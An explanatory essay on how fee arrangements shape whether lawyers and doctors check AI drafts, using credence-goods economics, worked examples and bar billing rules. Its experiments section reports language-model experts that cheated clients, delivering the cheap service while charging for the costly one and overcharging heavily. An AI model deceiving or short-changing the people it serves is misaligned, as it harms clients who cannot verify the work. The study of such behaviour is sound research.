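# How Fee Arrangements Affect Whether Professionals Check AI-Generated Work

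## Fees, checking and clients who cannot judge the work

Lawyers, doctors, consultants and auditors increasingly use AI to produce the first version of their work, and their clients expect them to check it. Checking here means the effort a professional spends finding and correcting errors in AI output before relying on it. This takes time, and clients can rarely tell whether it happened, because a document that was checked and found correct looks the same as an unchecked one. Whether professionals check therefore depends a good deal on whether their fees make it financially worthwhile.

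An AI tool can draft a legal brief, the written argument that a lawyer files with a court, in a few minutes, with a dozen citations to earlier cases. The lawyer could then spend half an hour looking up those cases and reading enough of each to see whether it supports the argument. If the draft contains an error that would have damaged the case, checking protects the client, saves the judge and the other side from having to find the error themselves, and spares the lawyer a possible fine. But the check takes half an hour whether or not it finds an error, and the lawyer can charge the client for that time when billing by the hour but not under a fixed fee.

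Some of the errors are discovered. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, mostly citations to cases that don't exist. By 10 October 2026 the database held 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal-software vendor. Invented cases are unusually easy to expose because anyone with access to a law library can check whether they exist. An argument left out of a draft, or a finding missing from the summary of a scan, can't be looked up in this way.

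### Credence goods

Economists call a service of this kind a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality or necessity even after receiving it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, adding to an older classification by Phillip Nelson. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) illustrate Nelson's classification with ordinary purchases in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Everyone knows what petrol is and where to get it. Clothes are a "search good", which the buyer has to inspect first, and wine is an "experience good", whose quality the buyer discovers by drinking it. A client, by contrast, can read a brief, file it and win or lose with it, and still not know whether the lawyer did the job properly, because the outcome of a case is not a reliable measure of the brief's quality. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and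 Subjective Evaluation* (2014) gives medical and legal advice as classical examples of credence goods.

The standard account of what goes wrong in such markets, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), distinguishes three failures. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) explains them with the example of a car whose cooler leaks. Undertreatment means giving less service than the client needs, as when the car needs a new cooler but the mechanic replaces only the gasket, and the leak soon returns. Overtreatment means giving more than the client needs, as when the mechanic fits a new cooler although a gasket would have been enough. Overcharging means billing for more than was provided, as when the mechanic fits a gasket but bills for a cooler.

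All three have a counterpart in checking:

- Undertreatment means skipping checks that are worth their cost. The lawyer files the draft unread.
- Overtreatment means making checks that cost more than the errors they prevent, as when a partner goes line by line through a routine letter that a secretary could safely have sent.
- Overcharging means billing for checks that nobody made.

Overtreatment is a concern even though nearly all the advice to professionals who use AI is to check more. Checking takes expensive time, and a client who pays $250 for $40 worth of protection loses $210.

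Which failure a client should fear depends on what the client can see and what the contract says. Dulleck and Kerschbamer imagine a garage whose customer pays only if the car runs afterwards. The theory calls this liability, meaning that the expert must deliver a service that solves the client's problem. Liability rules out undertreatment, but a dishonest mechanic will still do the minor repair and charge for the major one. If the customer can also ask for the replaced parts, the mechanic can no longer bill for work that never happened and can cheat only by doing real but needless work. Overtreatment therefore becomes a problem only once overcharging is impossible, since inventing work is always cheaper than doing it. The theory calls the customer's ability to see what was done "verifiability", but "observable service" is a safer name here because the term has nothing to do with verifying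 AI output. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, applies the same scheme to markets where the expert is itself an AI system.

This theory doesn't fit checking perfectly. In most of these models the expert sees immediately and without effort what the client needs, and the only question is whether the expert acts on it honestly. A lawyer with an unread AI draft doesn't know whether it contains an error and has to check it to find out. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set this kind of hidden effort aside in a footnote, as less specific to credence goods. Later work took it up, and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe the difficulty those models share, which is that an expert who earns the same margin whatever the diagnosis has no reason to lie about it, but no reason to put effort into it either. A professional with an AI draft is more like this expert than like the dishonest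 mechanic.

### Ways of paying

An hourly fee is payment for each hour of work recorded. American law firms have relied on it for about half a century, usually counting in tenths of an hour, according to *How the Billable Hour Can Survive Generative AI* (Perlin, 2025). Perlin quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Choi's version of a familiar complaint, that billable hours "encourage thoroughness but discourage efficiency". The effect on thoroughness matters as much for checking as the effect on efficiency.

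A flat fee, or fixed price, is one agreed sum for a defined piece of work, however much effort it takes. Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026*, a sponsored article, reports that UK and Irish firms bill 53% of matters at fixed or flat fees and 32% by the hour.

Under a contingency fee, professionals get paid only if they achieve a result, and the fee is usually a share of the money won or saved. Personal injury lawyers often work this way.

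Capitation is a way of paying for medical care in which a doctor's practice or other provider receives a fixed amount per enrolled person per period, whatever care that person receives. Its opposite is fee-for-service, in which the provider receives a separate payment for each service and so earns more by doing more. A provider under capitation earns nothing extra for additional care, and if the contract also makes it responsible for the cost of later care, it has a reason to keep patients out of hospital.

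### One check under four fees

A worked example shows how much these arrangements can differ. The figures are illustrative and use round numbers to keep the sums simple.

Suppose an AI draft has a 5% chance of containing a serious error. A check catches 80% of such errors and costs the professional $150 of time. An uncaught error costs the client $10,000 and the professional an average of $2,000 in penalties, including errors that courts or regulators never notice in the average.

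One check therefore removes an error 4% of the time (5% times 80%), which saves $400 on average (4% of $10,000). The check costs $150, so somebody should make it. This calculation excludes the penalty because a fine only transfers money between parties.

The professional does a different sum. Write *p* for the chance of an error, *c* for the share of errors a check catches, *L* for the client's loss, *F* for the professional's penalty and *k* for the cost of checking. Let *s* be the share of the client's loss that falls on the professional, and *b* whatever the professional can bill for the check. Then:

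- the check is worth making if *p* × *c* × *L* is greater than *k*;
- the professional gains by making it if *b* + *p* × *c* × (*s* × *L* + *F*) is greater than *k*.

The fee arrangement enters only through *s* and *b*. Everything else about the draft, the error and the lawyer stays the same.

| Arrangement | Professional's gain from the check | Gain minus the $150 cost | Is it made? | Error chance above which it pays |
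|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $80 | −$70 | No | 9.4% |
| Contingency fee, one-third share | $213 | +$63 | Yes | 3.5% |
| Capitation, 20% of later costs | $160 | +$10 | Barely | 4.7% |
| Hourly fee, $250 billed | $330 | +$180 | Yes | Any |

For the client's case, a check is worth its cost when the chance of an error is above about 1.9%. The threshold for checking is higher under all three arrangements without an hourly charge, so under each of them some drafts that should be checked are not.

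**Flat fee.** The price is settled before the work starts, so both *s* and *b* are zero. That leaves only the penalty, which is 4% of $2,000, or $80. The lawyer comes out $70 ahead by skipping the check, while the client's case loses $400 in expectation. This can happen even if the lawyer is not lazy and does not trust the software too much. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach the same conclusion with a more general model, in which a worker decides how much of a task to give an AI system and how hard to verify the result. Some workers in the model check less than their institution would want, even though they are rational and unbiased, because they bear the effort of checking while the institution bears more of the damage.

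**Contingency fee.** The lawyer now has a one-third share of the outcome. A check protects $133 of the lawyer's expected fee and saves $80 in penalties, which together exceed its $150 cost. Without the penalty, the lawyer would lose $17 by checking, because the lawyer pays the whole cost and keeps only a third of the benefit. The share in the outcome therefore brings the lawyer's interest closer to the client's without making them equal. In this example, a penalty of about $420 per uncaught error would be enough to make the check worthwhile for the lawyer, compared with $3,750 under a flat fee.

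**Capitation.** The medical equivalent of the brief could be an AI-written summary of a patient's test results, with the $10,000 as the cost of treating a condition that the summary missed. If the provider's contract leaves it with 20% of such later costs, and an insurer or public payer covers the rest, the check saves the provider $80 in later costs and $80 in penalties. The provider therefore makes the check, but only narrowly, because the $160 saved is just above the check's $150 cost.

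The $10 margin depends on the patient staying with the provider until the later costs arise. If the patient moves to another provider before then, the saving drops back to $80 and the check no longer pays for itself. If the provider estimates the chance of losing the patient at more than one in eight, the expected saving is less than the $150 the check costs. The calculation is different for a doctor paid fee-for-service. The check would pay if the payer's price list included it as a service, and a condition the summary missed might even bring in treatment fees later.

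Small changes in the figures switch the capitation result from checking to not checking, partly because the example allows only one kind of check, which is either made or not. Huang and colleagues let effort vary continuously, with quick checks catching the obvious errors and deeper ones requiring more and more effort, and they still find abrupt jumps between careful verification and none. If they're right, a firm shouldn't expect checking to decline gradually before it stops.

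### Why the hourly result is less comfortable than it looks

Of the fee arrangements in the table, hourly billing most favors checking. At $500 an hour, half an hour of checking brings in $250. The lawyer makes a $100 profit and also avoids $80 in expected penalties, while the client pays $250 for protection worth $400, so both are better off. The $500 rate is modest by current American standards. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) puts average standard rates in 2025 above $1,000 an hour at the hundred largest firms and at around $600 elsewhere.

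Suppose the draft comes from a much better AI system, with an error chance of 0.5%. The check is then worth $40 to the client's case, but it still costs $150 of the lawyer's time and $250 of the client's money. The lawyer still makes $100 on it, and so keeps checking. This is overtreatment, and the hourly fee does nothing to prevent it, because the profit on the half hour doesn't depend on whether there are errors to find.

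A worse problem is that the client pays for the half hour the lawyer records but can't see what happened in it. A lawyer who records the check without making it still collects $250, saves $150 of time, and takes on an $80 expected penalty. This leaves the lawyer $70 better off than checking honestly. A flat-fee lawyer gains the same $70 by skipping the check, because each lawyer collects the fee whether or not they check. Hourly pay on its own gives the lawyer a reason to record checks. Whether the lawyer also makes them depends on honesty, on the client's ability to audit the bill, or on a punishment for false billing that the lawyer expects to cost more than $70.

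Evidence from computer repair suggests that the main problem with hourly bills is overcharging for time. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report a 2016 field experiment in which researchers took computers to Austrian repair shops and varied whether the shop learned that insurance would cover the bill. Most of the fraud they found was overcharging for working time, and some was needless replacement of parts. This matches the theory's prediction that experts will sooner bill for work they haven't done than do unnecessary work. The experiment didn't involve AI, and a repair shop isn't a law firm, but a lawyer's time sheet is about as hard for an outsider to check as a technician's.

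The result also reverses if the client refuses to pay for checking. With *b* at zero, the hourly lawyer gains $80 from checking at a cost of $150, and for this one task has the same incentive as a lawyer on a flat fee. Large clients already refuse to pay for whole categories of work. The Hartford's *Billing Guidelines*, an insurer's terms for law firms, class file opening, data entry and checks for conflicts of interest as overhead that firms may not charge separately. Brightflag, which sells software for reviewing legal bills and so has an interest in the matter, writes that in-house legal teams do not expect to pay for basic research. Looking up whether a case exists is among the most basic kinds of legal research. A client could reasonably think that the lawyer should bear the cost of correcting the lawyer's own software. Refusing to pay for checking on those grounds would remove the only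 part of the hourly fee that made it profitable.

### How much weight the figures can bear

The 5% error chance is a guess, and real rates vary a lot with the tool and the task. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those are older tools, and many hallucinations do far less than $10,000 of damage. Still, if the chance of a serious error were 17%, even the flat-fee lawyer would check, because checking would save $272 in expected penalties. Below an error chance of 9.4%, the flat-fee lawyer loses money by checking, although the check remains worthwhile for the client at much lower rates. More accurate AI can therefore lead flat-fee lawyers to skip checks that would still benefit their clients.

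The $2,000 penalty is probably on the high side, at least for fines. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counts 524 recorded American instances of AI-invented material in court filings in 2025. Judges imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of them, most often between $1,000 and $5,000, and there were 59 referrals to disciplinary authorities. Only 208 of the instances involved lawyers; most of the others involved people representing themselves, whom courts may treat more gently. The count also includes only errors that a court noticed. Occasionally, though, a penalty is very large. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered one lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. If the average penalty were $1,000, the contingency lawyer would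 still check, but the provider under capitation would not, because its break-even penalty is $1,750.

When professionals can't charge extra for checking, the half hour also costs them more if they are busy. A lawyer with a quiet afternoon may value it at $150. A lawyer with another client waiting gives up the $250 that client would have paid, so the check no longer pays under the contingency fee or capitation either.

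The example leaves out reputation, professional norms and habit. Evidence from credence goods gives little reason to expect reputation to solve the problem, even though a lawyer known for careless filings should lose clients. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review the experiments and find no systematic effect of reputation on fraud. In one study, an undercover customer told some garages that she was new in town and looking for a regular mechanic, and told others that she was leaving. The prospect of repeat business cut the average diagnosis fee by about 37% but had no detectable effect on the quality of the repairs. Of the two, she could see only the price. Clients cannot see checking either, so it is hard to build a reputation for it until something goes publicly wrong.

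Norms seem to matter more. In a laboratory market with no safeguards, where cheating was profitable in every round, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that almost 30% of the participants playing experts gave their customers the right service in all 16 rounds. These participants had no professional oath to keep or licence to lose, and their task did not involve AI. Lawyers and doctors have spent years learning that they are responsible for whatever they sign, so one might hope for a higher figure among them, though 100% would be surprising.

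A lawyer who has read every cited case for twenty years may keep doing so out of habit, without ever calculating that it loses $70 each time. But habits formed on slow work may not last when drafts arrive in minutes. Huang and colleagues cite earlier findings that people check AI output less carefully when they are short of time or overloaded, and a professional who takes on more flat-fee work to make up for lower prices will often be both.

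## Laboratory markets for expert advice, with and without AI

Unlike the lawyer in the worked example, real people often don't do what pays best. Economists have measured how often in small artificial markets where volunteers play experts and clients for real money. More recently, language models have taken some of the roles. These markets follow the economic model Dulleck and Kerschbamer set out in 2006.

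### Why equal margins remove the motive to cheat

Each client in the model has a small or a big problem but doesn't know which. A cheap service fixes only the small problem, while a costly service fixes either. The expert posts a price for each service, diagnoses each client who comes in, and then decides what to do and what to charge. Clients know the posted prices, the expert's costs and the chance that their problem is big.

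Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that every client in this market gets the right service if three conditions hold: all clients have the same chance of a big problem and put the same value on a solution, a client who has had a diagnosis must stay with that expert for the service, and the market has either liability or an observable service.

When experts are liable for the result, like a garage that gets paid only if the car runs, clients get the right service but always pay the higher price. In effect, they pay a flat fee with a guarantee. Clients expect this, and an expert who asks too much loses them.

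When clients can observe which service they receive, experts can't charge for a different one. The only way left to cheat is to deliver whichever service has the larger profit margin (price minus cost), and this gains nothing if the margins are equal. Clients can work this out from the posted prices and avoid experts whose margins differ, which gives experts a reason to set prices that make their margins equal. This result assumes that experts who earn the same either way will provide the service the client needs.

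Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that the uniform hourly rates of many garages may be equal margins of this kind. That seems right only for a busy garage. A mechanic with customers waiting gains nothing from an hour of needless repair, because it displaces an hour of other paid work, but a mechanic with an empty workshop earns more from the longer job. Likewise, a law firm that bills by the hour earns the same whether or not it checks a draft, but only while other paid work is waiting.

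### A worked prediction

In Erlei's experiment, four experts compete for four clients, and prices must be whole numbers. A solved problem is worth 10 to the client and an unsolved one nothing. Half of all problems are big. The cheap service costs the expert 2 and the costly service 6. A client who hires nobody keeps 1.6.

With neither protection, an expert earns the most by always delivering the cheap service and charging for the costly one. Clients foresee this and expect an even chance of a solution, worth 5 on average, so they should hire an expert only if the higher price is 3.4 or less. Competition pushes that price to 3, which leaves the client with 2 on average and the expert with 1, and big problems are never solved.

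When clients can observe which service they receive, experts post prices of 3 and 7, earning 1 on each. Every client gets the right service, and clients pay 5 on average and keep 5. Under liability, experts spend 4 on average and charge everyone 5, so clients again keep 5 and experts earn 1 on average. Either protection doubles the eight players' combined earnings from 12 to 24.

Small changes in price can matter a lot. Suppose an expert whose service is observable posts a price of 4 for the cheap service and 7 for the costly one. The expert earns 2 on the cheap service and 1 on the costly one, so clients should expect the cheap one every time. Their average gain would be 1, and they would do better not buying. If the expert raises the higher price to 8, the margins are equal again and the client's expected gain rises to 4, so in theory clients should prefer the more expensive offer.

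### What 936 students did

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested the theory on 936 undergraduates in an experiment published in 2011. They varied four features of the market: liability, an observable service, competition between sellers, and whether clients could recognise a seller they had dealt with before. Combining these gave 16 versions. In each, groups of four sellers and four clients played 16 rounds, and participants earned about 14 euros on average.

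The simplest versions paired each client with one seller at random. Sellers could earn 1.6 by not trading, so the theory predicted no trade without protection and full trade with either liability or an observable service. With liability, clients traded more than 80% of the time, roughly as predicted, compared with about 50% without it, and the market achieved over 80% of the possible gains instead of under 20%. An observable service made no significant difference to either figure. The undertreatment rate was 53% with no protection and 60% with an observable service.

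The prices explain much of the failure. Few sellers posted prices with equal margins. Most set prices that made the cheap service more profitable, and then delivered it. Even equal margins didn't guarantee the right service. At prices of 4 and 8, where a seller earns 2 either way, the overtreatment rate was 38%. Individual sellers were also no more reliable when the service was observable. Only 16% of them gave the right service in all 16 rounds, a smaller share than in the market without protection.

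An observable service helped more when sellers competed. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tabulate the same human data for competitive markets in which clients couldn't recognise sellers. In those markets, undertreatment fell from 73% without protection to 53% with an observable service, and the share of possible gains achieved rose from 13% to 34%. Erlei and Meub call this a strong improvement, while Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter call the overall effect minor at best. Both descriptions are fair, since 34% is far better than 13% but far short of the full efficiency that the theory predicts.

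The result is discouraging for clients who are thinking of asking for proof of checking. A log showing that a lawyer opened every cited case would make that part of the service observable, so it would be harder to bill for checks that nobody made. But the experiment suggests that if lawyers still earned more by leaving the cases unopened, many would do so and not bill for the check.

### Language models as experts

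Erlei ran the same market for a single round, so that nobody had a reputation to protect, and varied who played. In one version, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, played all eight roles. In another, people recruited online played them, after a comprehension test excluded about 60% of recruits. In a third, the experts were language models acting for human owners, and the clients were people.

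The table gives results for AI experts instructed to maximise their own payoff. Incomes are totals for a group of four, and four clients who all stay at home earn 6.4.

| Experts and clients | Protection | Clients who hire | Clients' income | Experts' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, AI clients | None | 0% | 6.4 | 0 |
| AI experts, AI clients | Observable service | 0% | 6.4 | 0 |
| AI experts, AI clients | Liability | 100% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
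| Human experts, human clients | None | 66% | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Human experts, human clients | Observable service | 67% | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Human experts, human clients | Liability | 78% | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| AI experts, human clients | None | 44% | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| AI experts, human clients | Observable service | About half | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| AI experts, human clients | Liability | 78% | 7.6 | 12.4 |

Among language models alone, trade happened only under liability. The AI experts asked high prices and planned to deliver the cheap service whatever the problem, and the AI clients stayed away. Experts with no stated objective also cheated often. Changing one sentence in the prompt to instruct the expert to value fairness or the two players' total payoff made treatment mostly honest in the unprotected market. Trade still didn't recover, because clients couldn't see that sentence. Under liability, experts with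 the total-payoff instruction overcharged 92% of the time. This is consistent with the instruction, since overcharging moves money between the players without changing the total.

The human experts were much more honest. Between 15% and 20% of them overcharged, and roughly 30% planned to cheat at least one of their four clients. These rates are far below the undertreatment rates among the students in 2011. One possible reason is that Erlei's experts made all their decisions once, in advance, and had no earlier rounds in which to learn that cheating was profitable.

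Without liability, fewer people hired an expert when the experts were AI, and those who did fared badly because the model gave every client the cheap service. The mix of big and small problems differed somewhat between the human and AI markets, but with the same mix in both and no protection for clients, clients of AI experts earned 4.5 less per group than clients of human experts, and the owners of the AI experts earned 1.2 more. With liability, clients hired AI experts in the same numbers as human experts, but they still earned 3.3 less and the experts 6.6 more, largely because the AI experts charged a high price of 8.

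Erlei also gave some of the AI experts data on 300 choices by clients in the human market. Where the service was observable, this changed their prices from 4 and 7 to 4 and 8, which made the margins on the two services equal and so should reassure clients. It did, and 66% hired an expert, about as many as with human experts. The model then gave all of them the cheap service, although honest treatment would have earned just as much. Clients ended up with 4.8 per group, less than the 6.4 they would have had if none had hired an expert. Equal margins are a good sign for clients only when the expert is willing to treat them honestly for no extra profit.

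### Disclosing what the AI is for

In a further experiment, human experts could hand their pricing and treatment decisions to the language model, and a large majority did. Delegation rose by 6 to 9 percentage points when experts could choose the model's objective. The most popular choices were maximising the expert's own payoff and maximising the total payoff, while about a fifth of those who delegated chose fairness. A small majority therefore gave the client's payoff some weight, without knowing that clients might learn of their choice.

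Erlei then recruited 610 people as clients. All could see which experts had delegated, but only some could see the objective. The figures here are for the market without protection, and incomes are per person.

| Model's objective | Disclosed to clients? | Clients who hire | Client's income | Expert's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's choice | Yes | 80% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Expert's choice | No | 66% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
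| Always the expert's own payoff | Yes | 56% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the expert's own payoff | No | 70% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Disclosure helped most where experts had a choice. When the models' objectives were disclosed, the share of clients going to experts with a self-interested model fell from 53% to 11%, and the share going to experts whose model maximised the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%. With disclosure, this market achieved 74% of its maximum income, compared with just over half in the other three versions. Under liability, disclosure made no significant difference to income, as one would expect if clients already had a guarantee.

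As the last row of the table shows, experts earned most when their model was selfish and clients couldn't tell, and those clients earned less than the 1.6 they could have earned by hiring nobody. The experimenter guaranteed that every disclosure was true, but outside the laboratory a selfish expert would make the same declaration as a generous one. Erlei accepts that without regulation clients would probably treat it as cheap talk.

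Disclosure of this kind is also only loosely related to checking. The experts in the experiment delegated a decision and never reviewed it. A firm could truthfully say that it instructs its AI system to serve the client's interests and still send out the draft without reading it.

### Agents that meet again

Erlei and Meub repeated the AI-only market with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and added a version lasting 16 rounds. The single-round results were similar to the earlier ones. Every client took part when experts were liable. Without liability most markets collapsed, except where experts had instructions to maximise the total payoff and charged so little that they often lost money.

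The AI clients also misread margins. When the service was observable, experts with no stated objective posted average prices of 4 and 7, which should have put clients off, but every client hired one. Self-interested experts posted 5 and 9. Those prices give equal margins, and an honest expert charging them would leave the client with 3 on average, but no client hired these experts. The clients happened to be better off for it, because these experts also planned to cheat.

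Prices fell over 16 rounds, and nearly all clients were hiring by the fourth, but the experts didn't become more honest. In the competitive market without protection or recognisable sellers, self-interested AI experts undertreated essentially every big problem, while students undertreated 73%. AI experts given the total-payoff instruction undertreated 6%, and those given the fairness instruction undertreated 2%.

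Letting clients recognise experts had inconsistent effects. With self-interested experts, four clients earned a total of 55 over the 16 rounds when they could recognise the experts and 160 when they couldn't, compared with the 102 they would have earned by never hiring anyone. With experts that had no stated objective, recognition raised clients' income from 103 to 184.

Neither of these models is current, and a newer one might behave differently. But the clients' attention to price matters because, in the worked example, a flat-fee firm that checks a draft spends $150 more than one that doesn't. If clients leave the choice of firm to an agent that mostly compares prices, the firm that checks will tend to lose the work.

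### Honesty and effort

In all of these experiments, as in most of the theory, the diagnosis is free and perfectly accurate. The experiments therefore measure whether people act honestly on what they know, and provide little direct evidence on whether they would spend half an hour finding out.

If experts had to pay for a diagnosis, the theory would change considerably. At Erlei's equal-margin prices of 3 and 7, an expert earns 1 from either service and so gains nothing by being dishonest. But if a diagnosis costs 0.5, an expert who makes one and acts on it earns only 0.5, while an expert who skips it and always delivers the cheap service still earns 1.

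No pair of prices for the services alone will make a purely self-interested expert diagnose the problem if clients can't see whether the expert did so. An expert who diagnoses earns the average of the two services' margins, minus the cost of the diagnosis. An expert who doesn't can always deliver the service with the larger margin, which is at least as large as the average. Some other part of the expert's payoff has to depend on whether the expert chose the right service.

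Liability can do that. An expert who must solve the problem but doesn't know how big it is has to provide the expensive service every time, at a cost of 6. A diagnosis lowers the average cost to 4, so the expert would pay up to 2 for one, which is also its full value to the expert and client together. The corresponding rule for the unread brief would make the lawyer bear the client's whole $10,000 loss. Checking would then save the lawyer $400 on average for $150 of time, even under a flat fee.

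However, liability in the laboratory is perfect because the rules don't let an expert undertreat. A real client has to notice the error, connect it to the lost case and win a claim, and the expected penalty shrinks at each step. The 80% trade and efficiency figures are best read as what liability could achieve if no expert ever escaped it.

Helmut Bester and Matthias Dahm model the missing effort in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*. The expert can invest in a diagnosis that the client can't observe and that may still be wrong. Only the client learns whether the cheap service worked, so payment can depend only on the client's own report. They show that such a contract can produce the ideal outcome if delay costs nothing, because the expensive service can follow a failed cheap one. As delay becomes more costly, the contract works in fewer cases. Delay is often costly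 in legal work, since a brief that fails at a hearing can't always be filed again.

### What second opinions can do

Clients can also make payment depend on being right by getting a second opinion. In *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003) study a market where diagnosis takes effort that clients can't see, and clients can consult several experts. An expert who guesses may contradict another who made the effort, and lose the client. The chance of a second opinion can therefore encourage effort even if clients never learn which diagnosis was correct. But price competition can weaken this incentive, because experts who compete hard on price have less to lose when a client leaves. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky find that limiting price competition can make the market work better. Agarwal, Liu and Prasad (2019) study diagnostic effort experimentally in *Personal research,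 second opinions, and the diagnostic effort of experts*, so their work is closer to the checking problem than studies of markets where diagnosis takes no effort.

Agreement between two experts is evidence of effort only if they would probably have disagreed without it. Two mechanics who guess will often name different faults, but two lawyers who each forward the output of the same AI system may well agree, errors included, without either having read a page. A client who wants a second opinion on AI-assisted work has to make sure the second reader checks it against the original cases or records.

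Cost also limits second opinions. In the worked example, checking an unchecked draft is worth $400 to the client's case. If the first lawyer has already checked it, a 1% chance of an error remains, and a second check that again catches 80% of errors is worth only $80. At a price of $250, the second check is worth buying only if the client thinks there is at least about a 53% chance that the first lawyer skipped the work. If the client could buy it at its $150 cost, a chance of about 22% would be enough. The client also can't see whether the second lawyer checked any more carefully than the first.

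*Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) examines what dishonest experts do when clients can shop around. Clients can make two visits, and finding a new expert costs more than returning to the old one. They don't know whether an expert is honest or opportunistic. Opportunistic experts may sell the costly service to a client with a small problem, as usual. More surprisingly, they may also sell the cheap service to a client with a big problem. The low price discourages the client from looking elsewhere, and when the cheap service fails, the client comes back and pays for the costly one as well.

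This can happen on a large scale. Suppose the two services are priced at 2 and 5, a new search costs 1, returning is free, and one expert in five is honest. Xu and colleagues' formula implies that if more than about 54% of problems are small, the opportunistic experts give every new client the wrong recommendation, and clients accept it. Higher search costs make both kinds of cheating more likely. A second opinion only partly protects clients, because an opportunistic expert on the client's last visit always recommends the costly service. That rules out undertreatment, but a client with a small problem may still pay for the costly service.

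In this model, adding some honest experts can leave clients worse off when small problems and honest experts are both rare. Clients become more willing to accept a recommendation for cheap treatment, so opportunistic experts undertreat more.

The model leaves out the time and effort of checking, so it can't explain a lawyer who skips a check to save time. The professional's motive for undertreatment in the model also depends on the client noticing the failure and coming back. Xu and colleagues consider a version in which failures can stay hidden, such as an inadequate audit that comes to light only when the company goes bankrupt. If enough failures stay hidden, the professional loses that repeat business, and undertreatment disappears where big problems are common. By contrast, a professional who leaves a draft unread has already saved the time, so they do best if any error stays hidden.

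The model fits hourly billing better when the error surfaces. A firm that files an unchecked brief and then bills for correcting it earns money from both the mistake and the repair. Xu and colleagues test a contract under which a client whose cheap service fails pays only the price difference for the more expensive one. This removes the extra profit from failure, but some undertreatment remains because a cheap first offer still keeps clients from going elsewhere. For a law firm, the nearest equivalent is to write off the hours it spends correcting its own AI errors.

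## What lawyers may charge for AI-assisted work: the ABA, Virginia and English rules

Professional rules require lawyers' fees to be reasonable, even if a client would agree to pay more. Since 2024, several of the bodies that write or interpret those rules have decided what "reasonable" means when AI produces the draft. Their decisions affect checking because they settle whether a lawyer may bill for it and influence how far a fixed price has to fall when drafting gets faster.

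### Hourly bills

The American Bar Association (ABA), the national association of American lawyers, publishes model rules of conduct that nearly every state has adopted in some form. Its ethics committee interprets them in opinions that are influential but not binding. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the committee applied to AI a principle from a 1993 opinion that lawyers who bill by the hour may bill only for the hours they worked, however efficient they are. Its example is a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool, which then drafts a court document. The lawyer may charge for the 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft for accuracy and completeness, but not for the hours that drafting used to take.

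The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, took the same position in a practice note of 21 October 2026. According to Rose (2026), in *Law Society*, solicitors who charge by time may bill only time "actually and properly spent". They may charge for operating the AI system, reviewing and verifying its output, revising it and applying professional judgement, if this is consistent with the client care letter, which sets out the terms of engagement. Virginia also limits hourly bills to actual time.

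All three bodies therefore forbid the same kind of overcharging, and the ABA and the Law Society expressly count checking as billable work. Amitabh Lal Das, the chief legal officer of Hyundai Motor India, thinks AI could finish an associate's seven-hour task in ten minutes (Thyagarajan, *Law firms should bill fewer hours when AI cuts time*). At $500 an hour, the bill for that task would drop from $3,500 to $83. A half-hour check would add $250, which is three-quarters of the new total. An hourly lawyer would then have a strong reason to check, but also to check too much or record more checking than took place.

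The rules do little to help clients tell these apart, because a proper check can be quick or slow. Brandan Davies, a practising lawyer, describes clients who send him 20 pages of AI research when they have one question. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that offers a Tennessee ruling to somebody facing a charge in Kansas. The lawyer has to read the ruling, check whether Kansas law is the same, and compare the facts of the two cases. Confirming that the Tennessee case exists takes a minute or two but doesn't show whether the ruling applies to the client's case. Either check could appear on a bill as "review of AI research".

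The ABA committee wrote that how much checking a lawyer needs to do depends on the tool and the task. For instance, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to reread them all if an earlier test on a smaller set showed the summaries to be accurate. This is advice about competence, but it also gives a client grounds to object to a bill for rereading every contract.

Even where the rules let lawyers charge for checking, clients don't always have to pay for it, because a client care letter or an insurer's billing guidelines can exclude it. *AI and Legal Costs* (Lee, 2026) groups the Law Society's guidance with that of the Legal Aid Agency, which pays for publicly funded legal work in England and Wales, as relevant to reading time and billing. But much legal aid work pays a fixed fee, so a lawyer doing it earns nothing extra for a longer check.

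### Whether a flat fee has to fall

The ABA committee also addressed flat fees. It wrote that if AI lets a lawyer finish much faster, charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable. It reasoned that the test of reasonableness applies to every kind of fee and includes the time and labour required, and that a fee for little or no work fails it. It cited a Maryland case where a lawyer charged a flat $1,000 and did almost nothing.

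The economics of credence goods offers a decent argument for this. Clients who can't judge the work also can't judge how long it should take, so a lawyer who finishes in ten minutes can keep charging for seven hours without their noticing. Competition might eventually bring the price down, but clients who hire a lawyer once in ten years won't do much to speed that up.

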